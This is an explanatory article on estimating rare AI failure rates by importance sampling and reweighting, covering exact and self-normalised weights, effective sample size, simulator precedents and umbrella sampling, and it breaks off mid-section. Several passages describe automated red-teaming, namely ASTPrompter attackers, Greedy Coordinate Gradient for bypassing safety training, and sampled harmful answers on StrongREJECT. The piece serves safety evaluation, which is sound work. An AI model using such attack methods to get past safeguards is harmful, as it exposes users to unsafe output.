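# Estimating rare AI failure rates by biased sampling and reweighting

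## What reweighting does and how its error is measured

A language model's failure rate is the probability that a response meets a stated definition of failure, such as giving instructions for a weapon or issuing a command that deletes important data. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the model on typical prompts, have a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) decide which responses are failures, and divide the number of failures by the number of tests. If failures are rare, this ordinary sampling may never find one. The standard statistical remedy is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately samples from a distribution where failures are common, then multiplies each failure by a weight that corrects for how much more likely that distribution made it.

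The technique is much older than language models. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) traces its use for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding in 1950. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) gives the failure of an insurance company and electrical blackouts as typical applications.

Reweighting involves two distributions. The target distribution is the one whose failure rate the tester wants to know, such as the prompts a deployed model receives together with its responses. The biased distribution, which most papers call the proposal, is the one the tester samples from.

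### Why ordinary sampling fails

Suppose a model fails once in a million responses on average. A run of 100,000 tests then yields an average of 0.1 failures. About 90% of such runs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. The rest overestimate the rate at least tenfold, because even one failure in 100,000 tests gives an estimate of one in 100,000.

Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the failure rate is far below one divided by the number of tests, the sample average is almost always zero, so testers cannot use it to distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A tester who finds no failures learns only that the rate is probably not much larger than one divided by the number of tests.

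Deployed models can receive billions of queries a day. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed and TechRound reported, and by July 2026 OpenAI counted more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,500 times a day, or about once every 35 seconds. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a service with a million queries a day would average one such failure daily.

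How many tests would be enough? The usual yardstick is the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true rate. Write μ for the failure rate and N for the number of tests. For ordinary sampling, the relative standard error is

√((1 − μ) / (Nμ)), or very nearly 1/√(Nμ) when μ is small.

Nμ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures turn up. A hundred failures bring the error down to 10%. Owen calculates that this takes about 100/μ tests, which is a hundred million for a rate of one in a million and a hundred billion for one in a billion. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also arrive at a hundred billion for language models, where each test means generating a whole response.

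### Which prompt arrives, and which response the model draws

Whether a deployed model fails depends on which prompt a user happens to send and which response the model happens to give. Responses to the same prompt can vary because most systems pick each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a weighted list of candidates. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all prompts, of the probability that the prompt arrives multiplied by the probability that the model fails on it.

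Safety evaluations have mostly varied the prompt and taken one or a few responses to each. Angell and colleagues show that this can miss many failures. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adversarial wording meant to get round the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. When it instead generated 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. A request that looks safe on one try may have a failure probability of one in a few thousand.

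Researchers tend to study one source of randomness at a time. Wu and Hilton study models that always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. Angell and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, fix a prompt and ask how often the model's random responses to it fail. Reweighting uses the same algebra in both cases, but the practical difficulties are quite different.

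### The reweighting identity

Let x stand for one complete test, prompt and response together. Let p(x) be its probability under the target distribution and q(x) its probability under the biased one, and let f(x) equal 1 if the test is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the total target probability of all failures:

μ = Σ p(x) f(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, as long as q(x) is not zero:

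μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the biased distribution, in which each failure counts for p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. That ratio is the importance weight, w(x). In practice the tester draws N samples from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N:

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

If a failure is a thousand times as likely under the biased distribution as under the target, reweighting counts it as a thousandth of a failure.

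The identity requires only that the biased distribution give positive probability to every failure possible under the target distribution. If some of these failures have zero probability under the biased distribution, the estimate omits their share of the rate, and running more tests doesn't fix this. Angell and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires every response possible under the target distribution, failure or not, to be possible under the biased one. Owen calls this a safe harbour because it works for any quantity one later decides to estimate.

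Under that condition the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeated runs. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in a single run. Ordinary sampling is also unbiased, yet it returns zero nine times out of ten in the run of 100,000 tests above. Reweighting can keep the average correct while making estimates vary far less between runs, but whether it succeeds depends entirely on the choice of q.

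The weight often simplifies because the probability of a test is the probability of its prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. If the tester changes only the mix of prompts and leaves the model alone, the response probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on the prompt probabilities. If the tester fixes the prompt and alters the model, the weight depends only on the response probabilities. The tester can also draw from a mixture of several biased distributions, a form of importance sampling often called umbrella sampling, according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

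### An example with two groups of prompts

Suppose 0.01% of the prompts a service receives are dangerous, and the model fails on 2% of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million.

A tester who can tell the two groups apart draws 1,000 test prompts, half from each group. Within each group, the tester picks prompts in the same proportions as in real traffic, so every prompt in a group has the same weight. Dangerous prompts make up 0.0001 of real traffic and 0.5 of the test set, so each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The other prompts each have a weight of 0.9999/0.5, just under 2, because the test set contains about half as many of them as 1,000 prompts from real traffic would.

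Of the 500 dangerous tests, about 10 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.002, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of two in a million. The number of failures varies from run to run by about three either way, so the relative standard error is about 31%. A run could easily produce 7 failures, for an estimate of 1.4 in a million, or 13, for an estimate of 2.6 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million tests to produce ten failures on average and reach the same precision.

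The tester needs only about one five-thousandth as many tests because they already know which prompts are dangerous and what share of traffic those prompts make up. Errors in that knowledge directly affect the estimate. If dangerous prompts were really 0.02% of traffic, the true failure rate would be four in a million, but the tester, still using a weight of 0.0002, would report two in a million.

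### Exact and self-normalised weights

The calculation above used exact weights, but the tester cannot always compute p(x)/q(x) exactly. A common way to build a biased distribution is to multiply each sample's target probability by a factor that favours failures. The products no longer add up to one, and finding their total would require summing over every possible prompt or response. Without that total, the tester knows each weight only up to an unknown constant.

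Self-normalised weights get round this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of tests:

estimate = Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

The unknown constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The resulting estimate is biased, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√N, so in a large sample the bias matters less than the standard error. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) warn in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the bias can be far from negligible in small and medium-sized samples.

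Self-normalised weights also require the biased distribution to cover every test that the target distribution can produce, including tests that do not fail, because the denominator has to represent all of the traffic. In the two-group example, suppose the tester draws all 1,000 tests from the dangerous group. Each test now has a weight of 0.0001, and about 20 fail. Exact weights again give two in a million, with a smaller relative error of 22%. Self-normalised weights give 2%, which is ten thousand times too high, because the equal weights cancel and leave the failure rate among dangerous prompts.

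That is an extreme case, and if half the tests come from the rest of the traffic, the choice barely matters (a relative error of roughly 32% against 31%). But self-normalised weights can also do badly in less contrived examples. Hesterberg used 40 draws to estimate the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. With draws from a normal distribution centred on that threshold, exact weights had a typical error of about 0.26 percentage points. Self-normalised weights had a typical error of about 2 points, which is worse than the 1.6 points of ordinary sampling. Draws well below the threshold have enormous weights, so the denominator depends heavily on whether one or two of them turn up, even though they provide no information about the tail.

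Hesterberg recommends using exact weights for small probabilities whenever they are available. Owen's analysis also supports this, because a good enough biased distribution can push the error of exact weights towards zero, whereas the error of self-normalised weights has a lower limit. For a rare failure and 1,000 tests, that limit is a relative standard error of about 6%, however well the tester chooses the biased distribution.

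### The ideal biased distribution, and two ways to fall short of it

One choice of q would make the error of exact weights vanish altogether. It is the target distribution conditioned on failure:

q*(x) = p(x) f(x) / μ.

This distribution contains only failures, in the same proportions as the target produces them. Every draw has the same weight, p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so a single test would return the failure rate exactly. Hesterberg credits this result to Kahn and Marshall (1953).

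A tester can't use the ideal distribution directly, because its definition includes μ, the quantity the tester is trying to find. There is also no easy way to draw from it without knowing μ. A tester could sample from the target distribution and keep only the failures, but that is ordinary sampling, and in the two-group example it takes about 500,000 tests to get each failure. Angell and colleagues describe drawing from the ideal distribution as generally intractable for language models. The ideal distribution is useful as a standard for judging practical biased distributions, which should produce many failures, with the different kinds in roughly the right proportions.

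Yang and colleagues give a formula in which these two requirements appear as separate terms. Let r be the probability that a draw from the biased distribution is a failure. Let χ² (the chi-square divergence) measure how far the failures from the biased distribution depart from the ideal mix. To compute it, take the ratio of each failure's probability under q* to its probability among the biased distribution's failures, subtract one, square, and average over those failures. It is zero when the mix is exactly right. For exact weights,

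variance of the estimate = (μ²/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The first term in the brackets is the error from having too few failures, and the second is the error from uneven weights. The formula follows from the variance of one weighted draw, which is the average of its square minus μ². Only failures contribute to that average. They occur with probability r, and each has weight μ/r times the ratio just described. The average of the squared ratio is 1 + χ², so the average square is μ²(1 + χ²)/r, and subtracting μ² leaves the expression in the brackets.

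In the two-group example, r is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the first term is 0.99/0.01 = 99. The second term is zero because every failure has the same weight. Dividing 99 by 1,000 tests and taking the square root gives 0.315, the error of about 31% found earlier. The formula also covers ordinary sampling, where the biased distribution is the target itself. Failures then appear in the right proportions, so the second term is again zero. All of the error comes from the scarcity of failures, since r is only two in a million and the first term is nearly 500,000.

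To illustrate the second term, suppose the dangerous prompts are of two kinds, equally common in real traffic and each failing 2% of the time. The tester's search finds the first kind much more easily, so 45% of the draws are of the first kind, 5% are of the second, and the remaining half are ordinary traffic as before. Failures still make up 1% of the draws, and the tester still expects ten of them. But a failure of the first kind now has a weight of about 0.00011, while one of the second kind has a weight of 0.001, nine times as much. The divergence χ² is 1.78, which makes the second term 178, nearly twice the first, and raises the relative standard error from 31% to 53%.

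The average over many runs is still right, and the number of failures has not changed, but half of the true rate now depends on a kind of failure that appears on average about once per run. In more than a third of runs it will not appear at all. The tester will then report a rate near one in a million, and because the weights will all be similar, nothing in them will show that the sample missed this kind of failure.

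This is a problem of coverage, or how well the biased distribution reaches every kind of failure in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. Making failures more frequent does not necessarily improve coverage and can easily worsen it, because the quickest way to get more failures is usually to concentrate on the kind that is easiest to provoke.

### Effective sample size

Researchers often summarize the quality of a weighted sample by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. Elvira and colleagues define this more precisely as the number of draws from the target distribution that would give an estimate with the same variance. By that definition, the 1,000 tests in the first version of the two-group example have an effective sample size of about 5 million.

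In practice the variances are unknown, and nearly everyone uses a shortcut that needs only the weights:

effective sample size ≈ (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Owen gives a simple justification for the effective sample size. Averaging independent measurements of equal variance with fixed, unequal weights gives a result as noisy as a plain average of that many measurements. The effective sample size is N when all N weights are equal, and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined.

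The effective sample size is a good way to detect a poor choice of biased distribution. Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks, each with a random duration, takes more than 70 days. Owen first made all ten tasks four times as long on average. In 10,000 simulations, the effective sample size was only 4.9, and one simulation had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimated probability was 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of roughly 1%.

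For a rare event, though, the number can be a very poor guide to precision. Ordinary sampling would have needed some 240 million simulations to match that 1%, far more than 7,470. In the two-group example, the shortcut gives about 500 when the true value is 5 million, because it ignores what the tester is estimating. The large weights of ordinary prompts dominate its sums, even though those prompts never fail and so add nothing to the estimate.

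The effective sample size can also overstate accuracy. Elvira and colleagues consider the case where the biased and target distributions are the same normal distribution, so every weight equals 1 and the shortcut formula always gives an effective sample size of N, the maximum. They then estimate the probability of landing beyond a distant threshold. The relative error of this estimate grows without limit as the threshold moves outwards.

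For failure rates, it makes more sense to apply the same formula to the failures alone. Elvira and colleagues propose this version, and Yang and colleagues compute it as a fraction of the failures found. In the first version of the example, ten failures of equal weight have an effective size of 10, while in the uneven version, nine small weights and one large one have an effective size of 3.6. When failures are still a small share of the biased draws, the relative standard error is close to one over the square root of the effective number of failures, which gives 32% for the first case and 53% for the second. However, the calculation can only use failures that the tester has drawn, and Yang and colleagues caution that an unobserved kind of failure can make the true divergence arbitrarily large while the observed figure stays high.

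## Turning a search for bad inputs into a failure rate

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. It produces examples of failures, but Yang and colleagues point out that these don't show how often the failures happen. If a third of a red team's prompts draw a dangerous answer, the team learns that its prompts are effective, but not how often users send prompts like them.

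Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, argue that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method, and so be used to estimate a failure rate, "as long as the required importance sampling ratios can be computed". The red-teaming method provides the biased distribution, and the ratios are the importance weights.

The weights are hard to compute. Human red-teamers cannot calculate the probability that they would write a particular prompt, and nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send it. Researchers have made reweighting work by choosing settings where they control both distributions.

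### Precedents in simulated driving and walking

In 2018, two groups applied the idea to agents in simulators, where a program generates the test conditions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested one agent that drove a car around randomly generated tracks and another that kept a simulated human body upright. Failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. For each test, the tester drew an initial condition (the shape of the track or the pose of the body) from a fixed distribution. Drawing a condition took almost no computation, but running the agent took a lot.

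Uesato and colleagues chose which initial conditions to test by training a neural network to predict the agent's probability of failing from each one. The network needed failures to learn from, but the finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so they trained the network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent fell far more often. This works only if the earlier, weaker versions fail in similar situations to the finished one. The predictions can all be too high or too low by the same factor without changing the biased distribution.

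That distribution weights each initial condition by the square root of its predicted failure probability. The ideal distribution in the previous section had no square root because the tester controlled everything about a test. Here the tester controls only the initial condition, and the rest is random. If g(x) is the probability of failure from initial condition x, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²g(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√g(x). Suppose two tracks are equally common, and the agent always crashes on one and crashes 1% of the time on the other. The tester should run the harder track ten times as often as the easier one, whereas without the square root it would be a hundred times as often.

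To sample from this distribution, the program draws an initial condition x from the target distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted failure probability. Otherwise it draws another. Each condition it keeps gets the weight c/√f(x), where c is the average of √f(x) over the target distribution. Uesato and colleagues estimate c from a large separate batch of initial conditions, which keeps the final estimate unbiased and doesn't require running the agent. The probability of x under the target distribution, p(x), cancels out of the weight, so the tester never has to calculate it.

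The method found failures much faster than ordinary sampling. It needed 5 attempts to find a crash for the typical driving agent, against 1,000 for ordinary sampling, and 33 attempts to find a fall for the typical humanoid agent, against 110,000. Estimating the failure rate took more attempts. To come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of runs, the method needed 750 attempts for driving, against 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid, against 510,000. So on the humanoid the search was more than 3,000 times faster, but the rate estimate was only 34 times faster. Uesato and colleagues explain that a search can stop at the first failure, while an efficient estimate has to sample all the ways of failing. They also warn that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure from some initial conditions, a limited number of tests will often give too low a rate.

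Even so, the estimates were good enough to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. Selecting by the weighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice from those 36.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a stretch of motorway in California. Each test used random starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 random parameters that controlled how the other vehicles drove. The researchers chose the distributions of positions and speeds themselves and fitted the distribution of driving styles to recordings of real traffic, so they could calculate the probability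 of any test exactly.

They scored each test by the shortest time to collision, so near misses could guide the search before it found any crashes. Their search used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of tests, picks the most dangerous (the top 1% in their main experiments), shifts the sampling distribution towards tests like those, and repeats. In the resulting distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the self-driving car, and the ones behind it drove 20% faster.

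Biased sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, but the gain in precision was sometimes small. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 weighted tests gave a rate of 20 in a million with a standard error of 9, and 100,000 ordinary tests gave the same rate with a standard error of 14. A reference run of 1.3 million ordinary tests gave 12 in a million. With a looser definition of danger, which the search was not tuned for, the weighted estimate was 1.08 in a thousand, about two and a half standard errors below the reference run's 1.33.

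Each weight here is a product over hundreds of parameters, so small shifts in each parameter compound into very uneven weights. O'Kelly and colleagues limited this unevenness by letting the search move the average of each driving-style parameter by at most 0.01. They also caution that the estimated rate is meaningful only if the assumed traffic resembles real traffic.

### Wu and Hilton's task

Wu and Hilton brought the approach to language models by greatly simplifying the problem. They feed a model random strings of tokens and estimate how often its top prediction for the next token is a particular target token. The target stands in for a failure, though it need not be harmful. A computer can check for it without error, and many targets are available at every level of rarity.

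The random strings are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions. One produces hexadecimal characters, and another produces capitalised words run together as in computer code. Two more produce fragments of Python code, one always starting with "if" and the other ending with a colon. The other four produce English words, Spanish words, capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed", and a pattern of the form "A for American, R for Return". The random tokens are independent of one another, so the English strings are jumbles of common words with no grammar. It also makes p(x) easy to calculate, as the product of the individual token probabilities.

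Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, which are far smaller than commercial systems. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random strings from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could make roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls to estimate each target's rate. With that many ordinary samples, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

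### Reweighting each position separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling is the simpler of the two importance sampling methods. It still samples each position in the string independently but changes how likely each token is at each position.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and its top prediction is the token with the highest score. The gradient of the target's logit gives a rough, linear estimate of how much that logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging these estimates over many strings gives a score sᵢ(x) for each token x at position i. The biased distribution at that position is

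qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

T is a setting called the temperature, and lower values favour high-scoring tokens more strongly. At T = 1, a token with a score of 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to a token with a score of 0.

The scores are averages over strings from the biased distribution, which depends on the scores, so the method has to build up both together. It first draws 256 strings from the target distribution, computes their gradients, updates the scores and draws another 256 strings from the new distribution. After 256 batches, it averages the weighted estimates from all of them.

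The weights are exact because the method uses an explicit list of token probabilities for every position. The weight of a string is the product of pᵢ/qᵢ over its positions. Since the distribution for each batch depends only on earlier batches, each batch gives an unbiased estimate, and the average of these estimates is also unbiased.

This method's weakness is that it cannot capture interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favours the target only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of those positions has 1,000 equally likely tokens, so that they match in one string in a thousand. Because the method samples each position independently, it can make matches more common only by favouring particular tokens in both positions. If it favoured a single token, the sample would contain many matches of that token but rarely any of the other 999.

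### A random walk through the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling deals with interactions by scoring the whole string at once. If M(x) is the target's logit on string x, the biased distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

This is a tilted distribution, meaning the target distribution multiplied by an exponential factor that favours high scores. Drawing from it directly would mean running the model on every possible string, so Wu and Hilton use a random walk. At each step the program picks a position and suggests a replacement token, preferring tokens that are common in the target distribution and that should raise the logit, according to the gradient. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that uses only the ratio of q for the new and old strings, so the unknown constant in q cancels. In the long run the walk visits each string in proportion to q(x).

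The method for proposing replacements comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that finds token strings that bypass a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton present this as a demonstration that a red-teaming method can be adapted to estimate failure rates.

The method runs 32 walks in parallel. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each, which still depend on where the walk started, and keeps the next 2,048. This gives 65,536 recorded strings. Counting the discarded steps, the method uses about 1.5 times as many samples as the gradient method.

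The weights also require the constant that the walk avoided. Each weight is p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M(x)/T) over the target distribution. To save samples, Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the strings the walk has already visited, using the fact that Z is also one divided by the average of exp(−M(x)/T) over the biased distribution. Substituting this into the importance sampling formula gives

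estimate = Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T) f(xⱼ) / Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T),

where f(xⱼ) is 1 if the model's top prediction is the target token and 0 otherwise. This is the self-normalised estimate from the previous section.

The method is therefore not exactly unbiased. A walk of limited length only approximately follows q, which adds a further error that shrinks as the walks get longer. Self-normalised weights also need ordinary inputs in the sample, but the walk is designed to avoid the strings with the lowest logits, which contribute most to the denominator. If it visits too few of them, the denominator will usually be too small and the estimated rate too high. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimate Z makes little difference in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps.

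### Which method did better

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimated rate and is zero when the two are equal. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The "best constant" column gives the loss from using the same estimate for every target in a distribution, which is about the best ordinary sampling can do at these rates.

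| Model | Best constant | Gradient method | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The gradient method did better on the one-layer model, the two methods performed about equally on the two-layer model, and the random walk did clearly better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton believe the gradient method loses its advantage because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and respond more to combinations of tokens. Both methods had a lower average loss than two alternatives that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

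The results differ widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model with the "A for American" pattern, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 and the gradient method had a loss of 2.30, barely better than the best constant estimate. With English words, the gradient method had the lower loss, 0.99 compared with 1.31 for the random walk.

None of these losses is small. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if its estimates were all about four times too low, or all about eleven times too high. The methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not normally know the true rates and so could not make this adjustment. They add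 that for the rarest targets, the search often finds no examples.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the same experiments, acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have outperformed these two. It also proposes moving beyond jumbled tokens by using the output of another generative model as the input distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every string it can write, so the tester could still calculate p(x).

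### Unnatural prompts and negligible weights

Automated red-teaming often finds prompts that look nothing like what people write. A string of gibberish that no user would send has a target probability of practically zero, so a search might find thousands of such failures and still reveal almost nothing about the failure rate.

In principle, reweighting still works here, because failures that almost never happen should count for almost nothing. But the tester has used the whole budget on them and may have missed the failures that matter, which come from natural prompts.

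The search therefore needs to account for a prompt's probability. Wu and Hilton's methods do this automatically, because both multiply p(x) by a factor that favours the target token. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, try something similar with natural language. They train one language model, the attacker, to continue ordinary Reddit conversations in ways that lead another model, the defender, to produce unsafe text. The attacker's reward combines how unsafe a safety classifier rates the resulting text with how likely the defender would be to write the attacker's words itself.

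With Llama-3.1-8B as the defender, 39% of replies to ASTPrompter's prompts were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best of the other attack methods. When an untrained copy of the model was the attacker, 2.6% were unsafe. ASTPrompter's prompts were also more natural than those of AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method. Log perplexity, the average negative log probability of a prompt's tokens, measures naturalness and is lower for more natural text. It was 3.07 for the untrained model's text, 3.67 for ASTPrompter and 4.42 for AdvPrompter.

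Those figures are averages per token, but an importance weight depends on the probability of the whole prompt, so a small gap between them can change the weight greatly. The gap of 0.6 between ASTPrompter and the untrained model makes each token about 1.8 times less likely on average. Over a prompt of 20 tokens, that compounds to a factor of about 160,000. For AdvPrompter, the same calculation gives a factor of about 500 billion.

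Such prompts may still contribute to the failure rate, which depends on the total probability of all the prompts that cause failures. Any particular prompt of 20 tokens is extremely improbable, even a natural one. Hardy and colleagues also found that, for every method they tested, the more natural prompts succeeded more often. This is encouraging for reweighting because it suggests that a search can find failures without leaving ordinary language. However, training the attacker only to cause failures pushed it towards less natural prompts, so the reward has to include naturalness.

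Hardy and colleagues report how often their attacks succeed rather than a reweighted failure rate, but their set-up has most of what a tester would need to calculate one. The attacker and the defender are both language models, so each assigns a probability to any prompt, and a prompt's weight is the defender's probability divided by the attacker's. The reweighted estimate should come out near the 2.6% measured when the untrained model writes the prompts, because that test is ordinary sampling from the defender's own distribution.

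The result would still depend on whether the attacker's prompts were varied enough. A reward for harm and likelihood is highest for the single best-scoring prompt, so training can push the attacker to repeat itself. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) describes a way to train attackers that produce a wider range of natural prompts, though its stated reason for making them natural is that simple filters can block unnatural ones. A prompt that the defender would be likely to write also may not be one that a user would be likely to send. Finally, the defenders in these experiments had no safety tuning, unlike most models that people use.

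### Reweighting prompts in ordinary language

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate reweighted failure rates for prompts in ordinary language. Their prompts are school mathematics problems made from templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the target distribution, so p(x) is known exactly. The model answers each problem several times, and a failure is a wrong majority answer.

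Kim and colleagues found that failures were heavily concentrated. On one template, 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, came from problems that included the number 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. To find such patterns, they use the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the probability of each value in each blank separately, much as Wu and Hilton's gradient method adjusts each position. They also draw part of the final sample from the target distribution, so if that part is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

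For that model and template, with 16 answers per problem, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many tests as this method to reach the same precision. With 4 answers per problem, the gain almost disappeared, because more of the majority answers were wrong by chance and the failures were less concentrated. Across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of answers, with a tenth of the sample drawn from the target distribution, the median gain was just under threefold.

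The method also depends on ordinary sampling to get started, because it draws from the unchanged target distribution until it finds at least one failure. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method because their agents failed too rarely to get it started and gave no signal of a near miss. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. Their example rates range from about 0.03% to 2.6%, so failures were far easier to find than in Wu and Hilton's problem.

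No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reweighted the prompts of real users in this way. A company could try it using the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. It would need a large random sample of its users' prompts and a predictor of failure that takes little compute, and it would run the model mostly on the prompts that the predictor rated as risky. The company would not have to calculate the probability of any prompt, because p(x) cancels. But the method can only choose among prompts already in the sample, so if one prompt in ten million causes a failure, the company would have to screen tens of millions of prompts to find more than one or two.

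## Umbrella sampling with several overlapping biased distributions

Wu and Hilton's random walk draws every string from one tilted distribution. Physicists and chemists have estimated small probabilities in a similar way for half a century, but they tend to distrust a single bias. A mild tilt does not reach the failures, and a strong tilt reaches them but rarely produces the ordinary behaviour they must be compared with to estimate a failure rate. Umbrella sampling uses a series of biased distributions, each a little more extreme than the last, and combines all the samples into one estimate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Jake McAllister Dorman and four other physicists at the University of Nottingham, applies this method to text.

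### Origins in molecular simulation

In a simulated liquid, the probability of an arrangement of molecules is proportional to exp(−U/kT), where U is the arrangement's energy and kT is proportional to the temperature. *Nonphysical Sampling Distributions in Monte Carlo Free-Energy Estimation* (Torrie and Valleau, 1977) estimates the difference in free energy between two such systems, which helps determine whether a substance is a liquid or a gas. One can find this difference by simulating the first system and averaging exp(−ΔU/kT), where ΔU is the extra energy each arrangement would have in the second. But that average depends mostly on arrangements that the first system rarely visits.

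Torrie and Valleau therefore multiplied the probability of each arrangement by a factor that favoured the useful values of ΔU, and divided the factor out afterwards. *A Methodological Shift in Monte Carlo Simulations*, a summary of their paper, reports that this tripled the range of energy differences a run could cover and let them measure probability densities as low as 10⁻⁸. They chose the factors by trial and error. In one example, the factors ranged from 1 to 1.5 million. When one set of factors could not cover the whole range, they ran further simulations over overlapping parts of it. Larger systems needed more runs. Covering one wide range of temperatures took two runs for 32 particles and four for 108. In *Adaptive Umbrella Sampling* (1987), Mezei later automated the choice of bias.

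Chemists now often use the method to study energy barriers, such as the one a molecule crosses when it changes shape. *Free energies reaction coordinates*, a set of university course notes, gives an example in which the top of the barrier is about 22,000 times less likely than the starting state, so a simulation with 10,000 measurements would probably never record the molecule there. Chemists usually add an artificial spring that holds the molecule near a chosen point, and repeat the simulation, each run called a "window", with the spring at a series of points up one side of the barrier and down the other. They know the force of every spring exactly, so they can remove its effect afterwards.

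### Why small steps help

Suppose the score φ of a model's response follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a failure is a score above 5. The failure rate is then about 2.9 in ten million. If the tester multiplies the probability of each response by exp(5φ), the distribution shifts to a mean of 5 and half the draws are failures.

To weight those failures, the tester also needs the constant Z, the average of exp(5φ) over the target distribution, which is about 268,000 here. Ordinary draws cannot give a usable estimate of Z because the average depends almost entirely on scores near 5. Tilted draws cannot either, because their estimate depends on scores near 0, which are five standard deviations from the centre of the tilted distribution.

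A ladder of bias strengths avoids this problem. Suppose the tester takes 10,000 draws at each of the strengths 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Neighbouring distributions are one standard deviation apart, so the tester can estimate the ratio of their normalizing constants to within about 1.3%. Multiplying the five ratios gives Z to within about 3%. Counting the failures at strength 5 adds an error of a little over 2%, which brings the total to about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need more than two billion draws, instead of 60,000, to reach the same accuracy.

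The gain is smaller if the draws come from a random walk, because successive draws resemble one another. If a tester can calculate the exact probability of every draw under the biased distribution, there is no unknown constant to estimate, so this reason for using a ladder doesn't apply.

### Weights for the pooled samples

Let window k have bias strength b_k, so that it samples from

q_k(x) = p(x) · exp(b_k φ(x)) / Z_k.

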